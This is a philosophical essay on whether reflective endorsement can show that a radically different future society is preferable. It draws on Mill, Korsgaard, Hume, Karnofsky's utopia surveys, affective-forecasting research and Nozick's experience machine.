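# Reflective endorsement as a test of a preferred future

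## What the test asks, and who is asked

Reflective endorsement is approval that lasts after a person has examined both the thing she approves of and her reasons for approving. Moral philosophers use it as a standard for values, ways of life and sometimes whole societies. Advocates of a very different future also appeal to it. Many people dislike such a future when they first hear of it, and the advocates often answer that the dislike would fade if people thought harder, tried the new arrangements or grew up among them. They are then using the approval of certain people in certain circumstances as a test of whether the future is good.

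The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues along these lines about lives beyond the present human range. He borrows a formula from David Lewis in his reply to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, which appears in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Roughly, something is a value to a person if and only if she would desire to desire it, were she perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Nobody is perfectly acquainted with everything, so a person can have values she cannot yet grasp. Bostrom concludes that people might have to become posthuman to realise some of them, though he grants that the formula faces well-known challenges. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, holds that only the promise of a better state could give a morally compelling reason to become posthuman, and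 he finds Bostrom's case for that promise badly deficient.

### The schema

Arguments of this kind share a form:

World W is preferable to world A if judges J, under conditions C, would endorse W over A.

A is the world that people live in now, and W is the proposed, very different one. J and C are blanks, and most of the trouble lies in how people fill them. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from a similar template: a thing of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He says this leaves open what attitude "valuing" is, which kind of thing is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the "if and only if" holds necessarily or only contingently. His third and fourth questions correspond to C and J. Theorists of well-being have to fill the same blanks. Many of them say that a person's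 good is what she would desire in a suitable hypothetical situation. Murphy (1999) notes that they disagree about what that situation contains, though they seem to agree that it must include a good deal of information.

The claim that people would endorse a future is incomplete unless it specifies which people, and what they learn or experience before judging. For example, a future society might have no paid work, lifespans of about 200 years, and groups of adults who raise children together. Many forty-year-olds living today would probably turn it down after an hour with a good written description, some because they picture a century and a half of idleness. Their answer could change after two years in a pilot town, although no two-year pilot can include a 200-year life. People born in the society may endorse it without much thought, never having earned a wage or had exactly two parents.

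It is easy to confuse these groups of judges. For example, a sceptic doubts that present people would approve of a future on reflection, and an advocate replies that its inhabitants would be very content. The reply may be true, but it doesn't establish that present people would approve.

The conditions in C can also settle questions that the judges are supposed to decide. The outcome stays open if C requires only that the judges know the relevant facts and reason without mistakes, but if it requires that they have overcome their prejudice in favour of the two-parent family, whoever wrote the conditions has already decided one of the points at issue.

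### Endorsing and its neighbours

Endorsing something means judging, after consideration, that it is worth having or keeping. This differs from wanting, enjoying, consenting to or getting used to it, though all of these can look like endorsement to an observer.

People often want things they do not endorse. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill describes people who harm their health through sensual indulgence, though they know perfectly well that health is the greater good. Similarly, a nurse may long for a world without jobs after a run of night shifts, but think on a rested day that she would be worse off without her job.

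People can also enjoy a life without endorsing it. A visitor to the example society might love every week of a long summer there and still think a life of such summers would be thin. Mill gives the reverse case when he says it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He thinks critics who miss this have confused happiness with contentment. A being with small capacities, he argues, has the best chance of satisfying them all, but this doesn't show whose life is better.

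Consent is permission, and a person can permit an arrangement she ranks below the alternatives. A mother might agree to share raising her son with seven other adults because every good school in the district requires it. Her consent may be free enough to bind her, but she may still think the arrangement is worse than the one she gave up.

People can get used to something without judging it. A father who hated sharing his daughter with the group may no longer notice it after ten years. Mill says that a person of higher faculties can learn to bear the imperfections of his happiness, but bearing an imperfection is different from approving of it. A high satisfaction score in the example society could reflect any of these states, which is a reason to ask the inhabitants more than whether they are satisfied.

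### Four verdicts

Four ways of filling J and C come up again and again in arguments about new worlds.

| Verdict | Who judges | What the judge has to go on | In the example society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance verdict | Someone who knows W only from outside | Description and imagination | A reader of the proposal |
| Verdict after trial | Someone from A who has lived in W, or in part of it, for a limited time | Some experience of W, and memories of A | A couple back from two years in a pilot town |
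| Residents' verdict | People whom W has formed, or who have settled there | Long experience of W, often little of A | A woman of 120 who was born there |
| Idealised verdict | A person with full information who makes no errors of reasoning | Everything relevant about both worlds | Nobody: others have to work out what she would think |

A judge who does well in one column tends to do badly in another. The reader of the proposal has not adapted to the society, but she may not know what living there is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that philosophers disagree about how far imagination and similar experiences can make up for that. The woman of 120 has the knowledge, but the society that gave it to her also gave her the standards she judges by. A fully informed judge is defined as having neither defect, but nobody can ask her anything. Some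 philosophers call her the ideal advisor when they ask what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want.

Nothing in the schema settles whose verdict counts when they conflict. Mill has a direct answer.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill was defending utilitarianism, the theory that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, against the complaint that a morality built on pleasure is fit only for swine. He replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To determine which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who had experienced both.

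The judges must have experienced both pleasures, and in the comparison that interests Mill most they are also equally capable of appreciating both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly counts. Where the judges differ, the majority decides. Mill thinks their judgment is final because no one else can settle the question. Even to learn which of two pains is more acute, people must rely on those who have felt both. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, therefore reads him as making experienced judges the only measure of both the quality and the quantity of pleasure.

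Mill applies the procedure to "modes of existence" as well as to single pleasures, so it can also address questions about worlds. The judges decide only which mode of existence is more agreeable to the feelings, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". They could report that life without paid work is better to live, but they are not qualified to judge whether group child-rearing is fair to the children or whether the society burdens its neighbours.

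Mill's treatment of people who disagree is less convincing. He discounts the fool and the pig, who may disagree with Socrates, because they know only their own side of the question. Other people begin with high enthusiasms and sink into indolence, and Mill believes that they had lost the capacity for the nobler pleasures before they gave themselves over to the lower. He calls that capacity a tender plant, which dies in most young people if their occupations and their society do not exercise it. This is plausible psychology, but it lets him dismiss anyone who prefers the lower pleasure as no longer competent. A fair procedure would need a test of competence that did not depend on which pleasure the judge preferred. The loss of capacity also creates a problem for applying the procedure to worlds. If surroundings can destroy a capacity, then an emigrant who prefers the example society after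 thirty years may have discovered that it is better, or may have lost the ability to value what she left, such as the pride of earning a living.

A further objection is that nobody can experience both lives as the people who live them do. The philosopher Connie Rosati developed a version of this objection against ideal advisors, and Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates it with ice cream. Eating licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can then try peach and compare. Choosing between a life of close sympathy with other people and one of deliberate insensitivity to them is different, because the choice determines which sensibilities she will develop and which she will stifle. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Rosati argues that a judge who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no independent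 personality left with which to prefer one to the other.

Mill's judges are real people, and they seem more vulnerable to this than an imaginary advisor does. A woman raised by two parents who joins the example society at thirty-five will see its children from the perspective of someone who had two parents. A man raised there by eight adults who then moves to a present-day city has the opposite history. Neither can experience the other kind of childhood, however long they stay.

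Norlin points out that Rosati shows that the ideal advisor raises vexing problems, but does not show that such a person is impossible. He adds that her objection no longer applies if judges need to know only as much as they are capable of knowing. Mill could similarly weaken his requirement and ask for judges with partial experience of both sides, including people who have moved in each direction. The experiments in living he calls for in *On Liberty* would produce more of these judges. But their testimony would have known gaps, so although it deserves weight, it can hardly be treated as final.

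### Scrutiny turned inward

A different tradition puts less weight on how many lives the judge has sampled than on whether her approval holds up under scrutiny. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, called this "reflective endorsement". She asks why anyone should do what morality demands when it requires great sacrifice, which she calls the normative question. An account of where morality came from does not answer this question, and may weaken people's commitment to morality. Bernard Mandeville had suggested, with some irony, that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard observes that this could be a reasonable explanation of moral practice, but that nobody who believed it would stay committed to morality.

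The method follows from that danger. The first step is to find the true explanation of why people have the moral feelings they have. The second is to ask whether, knowing it, they still have reason to accept the demands that come with those feelings. Korsgaard says that for a philosopher who thinks morality comes from human nature, the issue is whether it is good for us to have such a nature. That philosopher no longer has to ask the realist's question, whether moral claims correctly describe some independent fact.

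Korsgaard says the method first appears in modern philosophy among the eighteenth-century sentimentalists, who held that people project moral value onto actions from their own feelings. Her main example is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that moral feeling comes from sympathy, our tendency to share the pleasures and pains of others. He adds that the moral sense gains force "when reflecting on itself", because it approves of the sympathy that gave rise to it. Korsgaard turns this remark into a general test, in which the judgements of any faculty have authority if the faculty approves of its own workings when it is applied to them. On Hume's account, the moral sense passes this test but the understanding fails, since the longer we reason about whether reasoning leads to truth, the less confident we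 become.

The test may seem too easy to pass, since a moral sense that approved of malice could also approve of itself. Korsgaard finds a reply in Francis Hutcheson, the earlier sentimentalist from whom she believes Hume got the idea for the test. People cannot judge good and bad from outside every point of view, but they have more than one point of view to judge from. The moral sense can judge itself, and benevolence and self-interest can judge it too. Hume accordingly argues in his later work that virtue serves the happiness of the person who has it. A disposition has authority if none of these points of view gives a reason to reject it. This makes the test harder to pass, though it works best where the points of view stay fixed. After 200 years of living without wages, people may have a different idea of their own interest from the one Hume took for granted.

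Bernard Williams, whom Korsgaard treats as Hume's modern heir, extends the test from a disposition to a whole society. On her reading, he regards a culture's values as a social world that people inhabit, and asks whether it is a good place for human beings to live. A theory of human flourishing, drawing on both the social and the physical sciences, would guide the answer. When two cultures really confront each other, the members of one may lose confidence in their values and drop them. Korsgaard's example is the decline of "masculine" and "feminine" as ideals. Critics argued that people who tried to live up to these ideals did not flourish, not that the ideals were false.

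Korsgaard also thinks that Hume stopped too early. She imagines a lawyer who finds a later will that leaves a client's fortune to a worthless nephew instead of to medical research. The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she suppressed the will. But she has read Hume, and believes her disapproval depends on the usual effects of injustice, which this secret act would not have. The feeling may still hold her back, but she no longer thinks it is well founded. Korsgaard concludes that approving of a disposition in general is not enough, and that each motive must pass the test as it arises. Much the same seems true of worlds. Someone who endorses the example society as a whole may, when she considers its institutions one at a time, still endorse the long lives but reject the group child-rearing.

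A person needs some standard for this scrutiny. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks Korsgaard how the reflective self determines what its reasons are. She answers in part that people draw reasons from a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A carpenter who values himself as the provider for his family will reflect carefully and reject a world without paid work. Someone born into that world has no such identity, and may reflect just as carefully and approve of it.

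### Evidence of value, or its ground

If the carpenter and the native of W disagree, whether one of them is wrong depends on what endorsement is supposed to do. It may be evidence that W is good, as the agreement of experienced tasters is evidence about a wine. Or W's goodness may consist in being endorsed, so that there is nothing further for the judges to get right. Korsgaard makes a corresponding distinction between two kinds of moral realist. Substantive realists think that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track independent truths. Procedural realists need only a correct procedure, and can say that its answers are right because the procedure yields them.

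It is hard to tell whether Mill treats the judges' preference as evidence of value or as what makes something valuable. His description of the judges as "qualified by knowledge" suggests evidence, as does his comparison with pain, where the sufferer reports something that is there anyway. But his insistence that their judgement is final suggests the other view. In his first chapter, Mill says that questions of ultimate ends do not admit of direct proof, which may be why he relies so heavily on informed preference. Lewis more plainly analyses value in terms of our attitudes. Norlin explains the general idea by analogy with colour: a thing is yellow because viewers of the right sort, in suitable conditions, would see it as yellow, and perhaps a thing is good because judges of the right sort, in suitable conditions, would see it as good.

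Suppose that nine in ten residents of the example society endorse it, and that its schools then turn out to teach every child to do so. If endorsement is evidence, its strength depends on a ratio:

P(residents endorse W | W is good) ÷ P(residents endorse W | W is not good)

If the residents' schooling would have led them to approve whether or not W is good, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the approval of nine in ten gives an outsider almost no evidence. She can look instead at the residents' health and friendships, or at how many leave when they can. But if endorsement is what makes W good, she cannot object that the schools made the residents unreliable, because there is no separate fact for them to get wrong. She has to argue that approval with this history does not meet conditions C, or that the residents are the wrong J, and her reason for either claim cannot assume that W is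 bad.

Disagreement also means something different on each reading. Suppose the people of A endorse A and the people of W endorse W, each after careful thought. On the evidence reading, at least one group is mistaken unless the two worlds are about equally good, and more information might show who is mistaken. On the ground reading, both groups may be right about what is good for people like themselves. A defender of W who wants one answer for everybody must then give a reason for preferring one group's judgment to the other's.

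Someone who offers endorsement as evidence that W is good must say what else makes it good, and must allow that other evidence could outweigh even a unanimous vote. Someone who offers endorsement as the ground of W's goodness must explain why a planner could not make any world good by producing inhabitants who would endorse it. Lewis is uneasy about this second problem. He writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but "it comes too close for comfort".

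## Judging a world from a description

Most people who give an opinion on a proposed world have only read or heard about it. Their opinion depends on what they picture from the description and how well they can predict what living there would be like. People make mistakes at both steps. Psychologists have measured some of these mistakes, and advocates of new worlds can cite them as a reason to discount a hostile first reaction.

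### How described utopias fare

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tested whether any description of an ideal society appeals to most people. He gathered utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and had several hundred people, recruited online, rate them on a five-point scale. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports that no utopia averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a short passage about freedom, which describes a world where people may do whatever they want if they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything and choose their children's education, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Karnofsky compares it to the framework in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where people who dislike their society can leave and start another. He had not expected the freedom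 passage to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government did very badly.

An average below 4 doesn't mean respondents rejected the utopia, and very different ratings can produce the same average. If half the respondents give a utopia 5 and half give it 2, it averages 3.5, and so does a utopia that everyone finds mildly pleasant. A planner might build the first for those who love it and leave the others alone, while nobody may want to move to the second. A sample that leans so far to one side politically is also a poor guide to what people in general would think.

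The winning passage ends by assuring readers that everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships and activities they enjoy, so respondents didn't have to predict how the residents would feel. A version without this assurance still came third, so the promise of happiness doesn't explain all of the passage's appeal. But most of the top-scoring utopias also promised material abundance, which makes it hard to tell whether respondents were drawn to the freedom or the wealth. Even with happiness guaranteed, the average score was below 4. Either respondents didn't believe the guarantee, or some of them wanted something from a society besides feeling fulfilled in it.

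People agreed much more readily about single improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky gives three that scored 4.5 or higher: nobody goes hungry, there is no violent conflict, and there is no discrimination by race or gender. Part of the gap may be arithmetic. If a utopia has ten features, each acceptable to 90 per cent of readers, and a reader's view of one feature is unrelated to her view of the others, then about 35 per cent of readers (0.9 to the tenth power) will accept all ten. Readers can also imagine "no one goes hungry" as a change to the place where they already live, whereas a complete society requires them to imagine replacing their familiar surroundings too.

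### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias put readers off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He tests this on *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, literature, chess or tennis. He grants that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement for most people, but when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. He likes it less when he learns that members raise children communally and treat personal thanks as taboo.

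A described utopia can seem dull because it lacks conflict. People get satisfaction from dealing with difficulties, and they often become friends through shared trouble or by making fun of someone. If an author removes the trouble, readers may suspect that the friendships have gone too. A detailed description can also make the world seem homogeneous, because readers who see one way of life tend to imagine everyone living it, and any particular way of life appeals to only a small fraction of the population. The world can seem alien because people value many things they can't name, and an imaginary world contains so much less than the real one that something always seems to be missing.

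Some of these complaints are stronger objections to the world described than others. A described world often seems homogeneous only because no author can set out thousands of ways of life in a readable book. If group child-rearing in the example society is optional, its advocate can say so, and the complaint is then much weaker. The prediction of dullness may be correct. If the advocate intends to remove every serious difficulty, a reader who expects to miss them has found a drawback of the proposal. The feeling of alienness is harder to interpret because it reflects both missing information and status quo bias, a preference for what exists because it exists.

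Karnofsky suggests that a description of today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people living a thousand years ago, even though today's world is probably much better than theirs. This is plausible, but we can't ask them, and the judgement that today's world is better comes from people who live in it. Someone who doubts residents' verdicts would want further evidence, such as the fall in child deaths, which a medieval parent could also have recognised as an improvement.

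An author can avoid much of the trouble by writing abstractly, as in the freedom passage. Readers then fill the gaps with whatever they like about their present lives. But the result is hard to picture, so few find it compelling. Karnofsky therefore lays out a range of worlds. The most conservative is exactly like today's except that cancer doesn't exist. In the most radical, everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time, which many people regard as a nightmare. A middle case is a society where nobody needs to work for food or medical care, but people still compete to make art, games and scientific discoveries, and still suffer jealousy and disappointment. A slightly more radical version adds widespread calm, achieved through meditation and similar practices, and he thinks it already seems a little duller and more alien.

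Karnofsky's last world is a waiting room with doors to the other four. Each citizen picks a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, she might keep the power to return at any moment, or forget the room exists and find herself back in it after ten years. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly plausible and satisfying, though he wouldn't say so of any of the other four worlds. He is approving in advance of a procedure for trying worlds, which he can do without trusting his opinion of any one of them. He also thinks people are entirely justified in resisting a substantially different world if they have not been through the gradual process that would lead to it. If he is right, readers can reasonably rate radical utopias poorly even when the utopias are good.

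### Shock as evidence

In *Eutopia is Scary*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) asks what would happen if someone brought Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a successful future to disturb people today in the same way, because it would be better and not because of some hidden flaw. Writers who want to recommend a utopia usually make it safe and comforting instead, which Yudkowsky thinks is one reason their utopias fail.

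He adds that "I shock you therefore I'm right" is a terrible argument, since the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse. If good and bad futures are about equally likely to shock a reader, she learns little from her shock, just as she learns little from the approval of residents whose schools taught them to approve. An advocate can use this to answer someone who rejects W merely because it is shocking, but it does not support W. If most large changes are for the worse, a reader who knows only that W is very different should still doubt it.

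Yudkowsky also describes an experiment on himself, in which he tried to invent a better world where he would be out of place. He included any arguably good idea that offended him. He prized science as public knowledge, so he made it unacceptable in this world to discuss science in public, for the same reason that people don't reveal the end of a film. To his surprise, he was drawn to this world. He began to think that perhaps textbooks did take the fun out of science, and that personal competition, which had appalled him, might be a legitimate motive.

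His opinion had changed although he had observed nothing new, since he had made up the whole world himself. He may have noticed merits that his first reaction had hidden, or worn down sound objections. He comments that it is probably wise not to visualise one's better future in too much detail. This is the experience of one unusually imaginative person, but it gives reason to doubt that a longer and more vivid description always produces a more reliable verdict.

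### Concrete and sublime utopias

Authors also have to decide how much of the future they want readers to understand. A concrete utopia gives details on a human scale, such as who owns the land and how people spend the afternoon, while a sublime utopia emphasises how far the future would exceed what readers can grasp.

A concrete utopia risks being much too small. Bostrom's case for posthuman lives relied on values that people cannot yet grasp. He imagines great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have missed nearly everything that matters about human life. A reader who rejects the example society because she imagines a century and a half of idleness may be making the apes' mistake in reverse, because she is picturing her present mind with 150 more years to fill. People with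 greater capacities might find things to do that she cannot imagine.

Sublime utopias avoid that error, but their descriptions have less content. A believer can want a heaven of hymns and reunited families, or object to it if he can't stand hymns. Eternal union with God, of a kind no finite mind can comprehend, may be a more accurate description, but it gives him much less to judge. Someone who approves of a world described this way is mostly trusting its author, and two people who approve of it may have imagined quite different things.

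Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" tries to get around the difficulty of judging a world from a description by asking readers to recall the best moments of their lives and imagine going further in the same direction. The method has some evidence behind it. People have experienced moments of great joy or love, so a life can contain at least that much, and there is no obvious reason why human brains should mark the limit of what is possible. But the method also assumes that a life keeps getting better the further it goes in that direction, and this assumption is weak. A person may treasure an hour of rapture and have no wish for a decade of it. Human values might not extend to very different and more intense experiences in the way the method supposes. In any case, a reader can approve of the direction without having judged the world it leads to.

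### What people say they want

*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people do share ideas of a good society, despite the poor ratings. The study examined the visions of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all four countries, a majority of the sample converged on a few utopias, which the researchers call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. How common each one was varied by country.

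This is compatible with Karnofsky's results. The four shared visions differ from one another, and a world that delighted the futurists would probably dismay the primitivists. A city of towers and long-lived citizens could be the favourite of a large group in every country and still get a mediocre average rating. Agreement on a broad profile also leaves open most of the details that offend readers of complete utopias. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends a short story about the future that he expects some people to read as a utopia and others as a dystopia.

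Fernando and colleagues hope that the shared visions will provide common ground for conversations across borders about a better future, and the visions may well do so. But the people in the study had not lived in a Modern Green or Futurist society, just as Karnofsky's respondents had not lived in his. Their agreement shows which descriptions attract people, but they could all be making the same mistake about what it would be like to live there.

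### Looking at the difference

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. People are often right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them, partly because they focus on the event and overlook what else will be going on.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, named this mistake the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole while attending to one part, they give that part too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman tested this on 1,993 undergraduates at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. They randomly assigned each student to rate either their own life or the life of a student who shared their values and interests at one of the other universities. Students rated life overall and eleven aspects of it on a scale from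 −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied).

The researchers could then compare the regional difference that residents reported with the one that outsiders predicted. In the table, a positive number means California scored higher. The figures are adjusted for demographic differences between the samples.

| Aspect of life | Difference in residents' own ratings | Difference predicted by Midwesterners | Difference predicted by Californians |
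|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Californians were no more satisfied with their lives than Midwesterners, but students in both regions expected them to be. The students correctly predicted that Californians would be much happier with their winters, but wrongly assumed that winters make much difference to how people rate their lives. They expected Californians to be more satisfied overall because of the climate and cultural opportunities, yet residents of the two regions hardly differed in their satisfaction with cultural opportunities. On safety, the students got the direction of the difference between the regions wrong.

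The adjustment for demographics matters because 78 per cent of the Midwestern sample was white, compared with 25 per cent of the Californian one. Schkade and Kahneman therefore checked white students separately and found average satisfaction of 2.95 in the Midwest and 2.98 in California. The study is also limited because it compared residents with outsiders and did not follow anyone who moved. The error of 0.57 points was modest, at less than a third of the standard deviation of the predictions. Ohio and California are also very similar places by the standards of the example society.

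An illusion of this kind could still be larger where the worlds differ more, because a proposal for a new society mainly describes how it would differ from ours. A reader who hears about a world without paid work thinks about work, but a resident of that world would probably spend an ordinary morning thinking about breakfast, a sore knee or a quarrel with her sister. The author left such things out because they are the same everywhere.

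The illusion can mislead either side of the argument. The students overrated California, which was the attractive option. An enthusiast who reads that nobody in the example society has a boss may exaggerate how much better this makes the residents feel, and a sceptic may exaggerate how much they miss having a career. Schkade and Kahneman began the project to learn how accurately people can predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. They suspected that people would underestimate how far those generations would adapt.

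Knowing someone who lives a certain kind of life seems to help people judge it. In a separate questionnaire, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the lives of paraplegics, including how often they were in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that bad moods took up 43 per cent of the time and good moods 32 per cent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 per cent bad and 53 per cent good. The study did not randomly assign students to these groups, and people may like to think that their friends are happy. But if the effect is real, a reader could better judge the example society in advance by getting to know a few people who already live without wages or raise children in groups.

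Question order can also distort the ratings that researchers use as the correct answer. Schkade and Kahneman describe earlier work in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. People can therefore fall for the focusing illusion when judging their present lives too, and a survey of residents that opened with ten questions about the joys of not working would produce a misleading result.

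### Forgetting that people cope

People also underestimate their ability to recover. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compares the mental processes that soften bad experiences to an immune system. People find reasons why a job they lost was a poor fit, or why a failed marriage could never have worked. They are mostly unaware of doing this, so they don't account for it when they predict how long they will feel bad.

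Gilbert and colleagues found such overestimates in six studies of reactions to the end of a romance, failure to get tenure, an electoral defeat, unflattering feedback on one's personality, an account of a child's death, and rejection by an employer. In the tenure study, they compared the forecasts of academics awaiting a decision with the reported happiness of others who had already received one. Those who had been denied tenure were happier than those still waiting expected to be if denied.

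The employment study tested the explanation more directly. Students applied for a well-paid task, and the experimenters rejected all of them. Some believed that a single person had made the decision, others that a panel had agreed on it. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss than a panel's, so the first group could console themselves more easily, and ten minutes later they had recovered better. But students making forecasts expected to feel equally bad in both cases, as one would predict if they had forgotten that they would console themselves.

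Serious illness changes daily life more than a breakup or a rejection does, so evidence about it is more relevant to judging worlds. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people with kidney failure who were on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, usually for several hours three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person. For a week, both groups carried handheld computers that prompted them to record their mood several times a day, so the results didn't depend on their memory of how they had felt. The researchers found no evidence that the patients' moods were worse than those of the healthy group. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel far worse than the patients actually felt.

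With 49 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, and they studied only patients well enough to take part. Even so, the gap between the moods healthy people imagined and the moods patients recorded is hard to attribute to chance.

### How much of the error is real

Adaptation has limits, and some of the best evidence for them comes from disability. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) used national surveys that interviewed the same people every year to compare the life satisfaction of 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and recovered little in the following years.

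This conflicts with the popular summary of the field, that people get used to anything. It conflicts less with the dialysis study than it may appear to, because Riis and colleagues recorded momentary mood, while Lucas analysed answers to a question about life as a whole. A man who can no longer climb stairs may laugh as often as he used to and still judge, when asked, that his life has become worse. Schkade and Kahneman themselves noted that adaptation has limits, since Midwesterners went on disliking their winters. The evidence suggests that outsiders often overestimate the effect of a change on feelings, but not that the effect is zero.

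Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that even the overestimate came partly from how psychologists asked their questions. In a typical study, a voter predicts how she will feel if her candidate loses, and after the election the researchers ask how she is feeling in general. She may have taken the first question to be about the defeat and the second to be about her overall mood, which also depends on the rest of her life. Her two answers would then differ even if she had made no mistake. When Levine and colleagues instead asked people how they felt about the event itself, forecasts of intensity were much more accurate.

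Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, including studies whose questions did not have this ambiguity. They also criticised the new experiments. The dispute was mainly about the initial strength of feelings. Levine and colleagues were more willing to accept that people overestimate how long feelings last, and duration matters more to someone considering spending her life in W.

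The criticism applies less to the California study, because students in both conditions rated satisfaction with "life overall" on the same scale. But the distinction Levine and colleagues drew is still useful. A teacher who reads about the example society may predict that she would feel sad about not having a job. She could be right that she would feel sad whenever she thought about it, but wrong to infer that she would be a sad person, because she might think about it only twice a month.

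### From a wrong forecast to a wrong verdict

An advocate of W might argue that the reader's rejection of W rests on a mistake, and that she would withdraw it if she knew better. On this view, she rejects W because she expects to be miserable there, but people overestimate how miserable changes will make them, and for how long.

A man who turns down the 200-year life only because he expects to be bored should become less confident once he learns how badly people predict such things. His boredom would probably take up less of his life than he thinks. But he shouldn't simply reverse his opinion, since people usually predict correctly whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, and Lucas found losses that lasted.

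Other readers had never relied on a forecast. Suppose a woman rejects group child-rearing because she believes every child is owed two people who will put that child first. If the advocate could prove that she and the children would be cheerful in the example society, she could accept the proof and still object. To change her mind, the advocate would have to argue about what children are owed. One way to tell the two kinds of reader apart is to guarantee them happiness in W and see who still declines. Karnofsky's respondents had something like that guarantee in the freedom passage, and their average rating was still below 4.

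Many people are in between. They treat their dread of a new world as a sign that something is wrong with it, without being able to say what. The research on forecasting makes their dread weaker evidence, but it doesn't settle whether something is wrong. An advocate would have to help them work out what they are afraid of losing, and then discuss that.

Bereavement is perhaps the clearest case where a person can mispredict her feelings and still evaluate an outcome correctly. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which people who had lost a loved one had good feelings as often as normal within a year. A wife who expects to be inconsolable for a decade if her husband dies is probably wrong. But she has not overestimated how bad his death would be, because she cares about him as well as about her own state of mind.

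People can care about ways of life in a similar way. The father who hated sharing his daughter with seven other adults predicted that he would always mind, but after ten years he no longer noticed it. If someone had told him at the start that he would stop minding, he might have counted that as another reason to refuse.

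## Separating dislike of change from dislike of the world

A reader who turns down W even when she is guaranteed to be happy there may object to something in W, or she may just not want to give up the life she has. The two refusals look alike to an observer. The best-studied example of such a refusal involves the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences she likes. Philosophers have used it since the 1970s to argue that people care about more than how they feel. More recently, some have surveyed people to check whether those who refuse the machine are attached to reality or only to the lives they already have.

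### What the machine offers

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. While inside, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, she plugs in for the rest of her life.

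Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He says people want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, and want to be a certain sort of person. There is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Nozick then adds a transformation machine, which turns the user into whatever sort of person she wants to be, and a result machine, which brings about whatever results she would have produced in the world. He finds these disturbing too, and suggests that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

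Nozick's target is hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is valuable for its own sake. Nozick treats people's refusal to enter the machine as evidence of that value, not as its source. He says that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. The refusal is much weaker evidence if something else explains it equally well.

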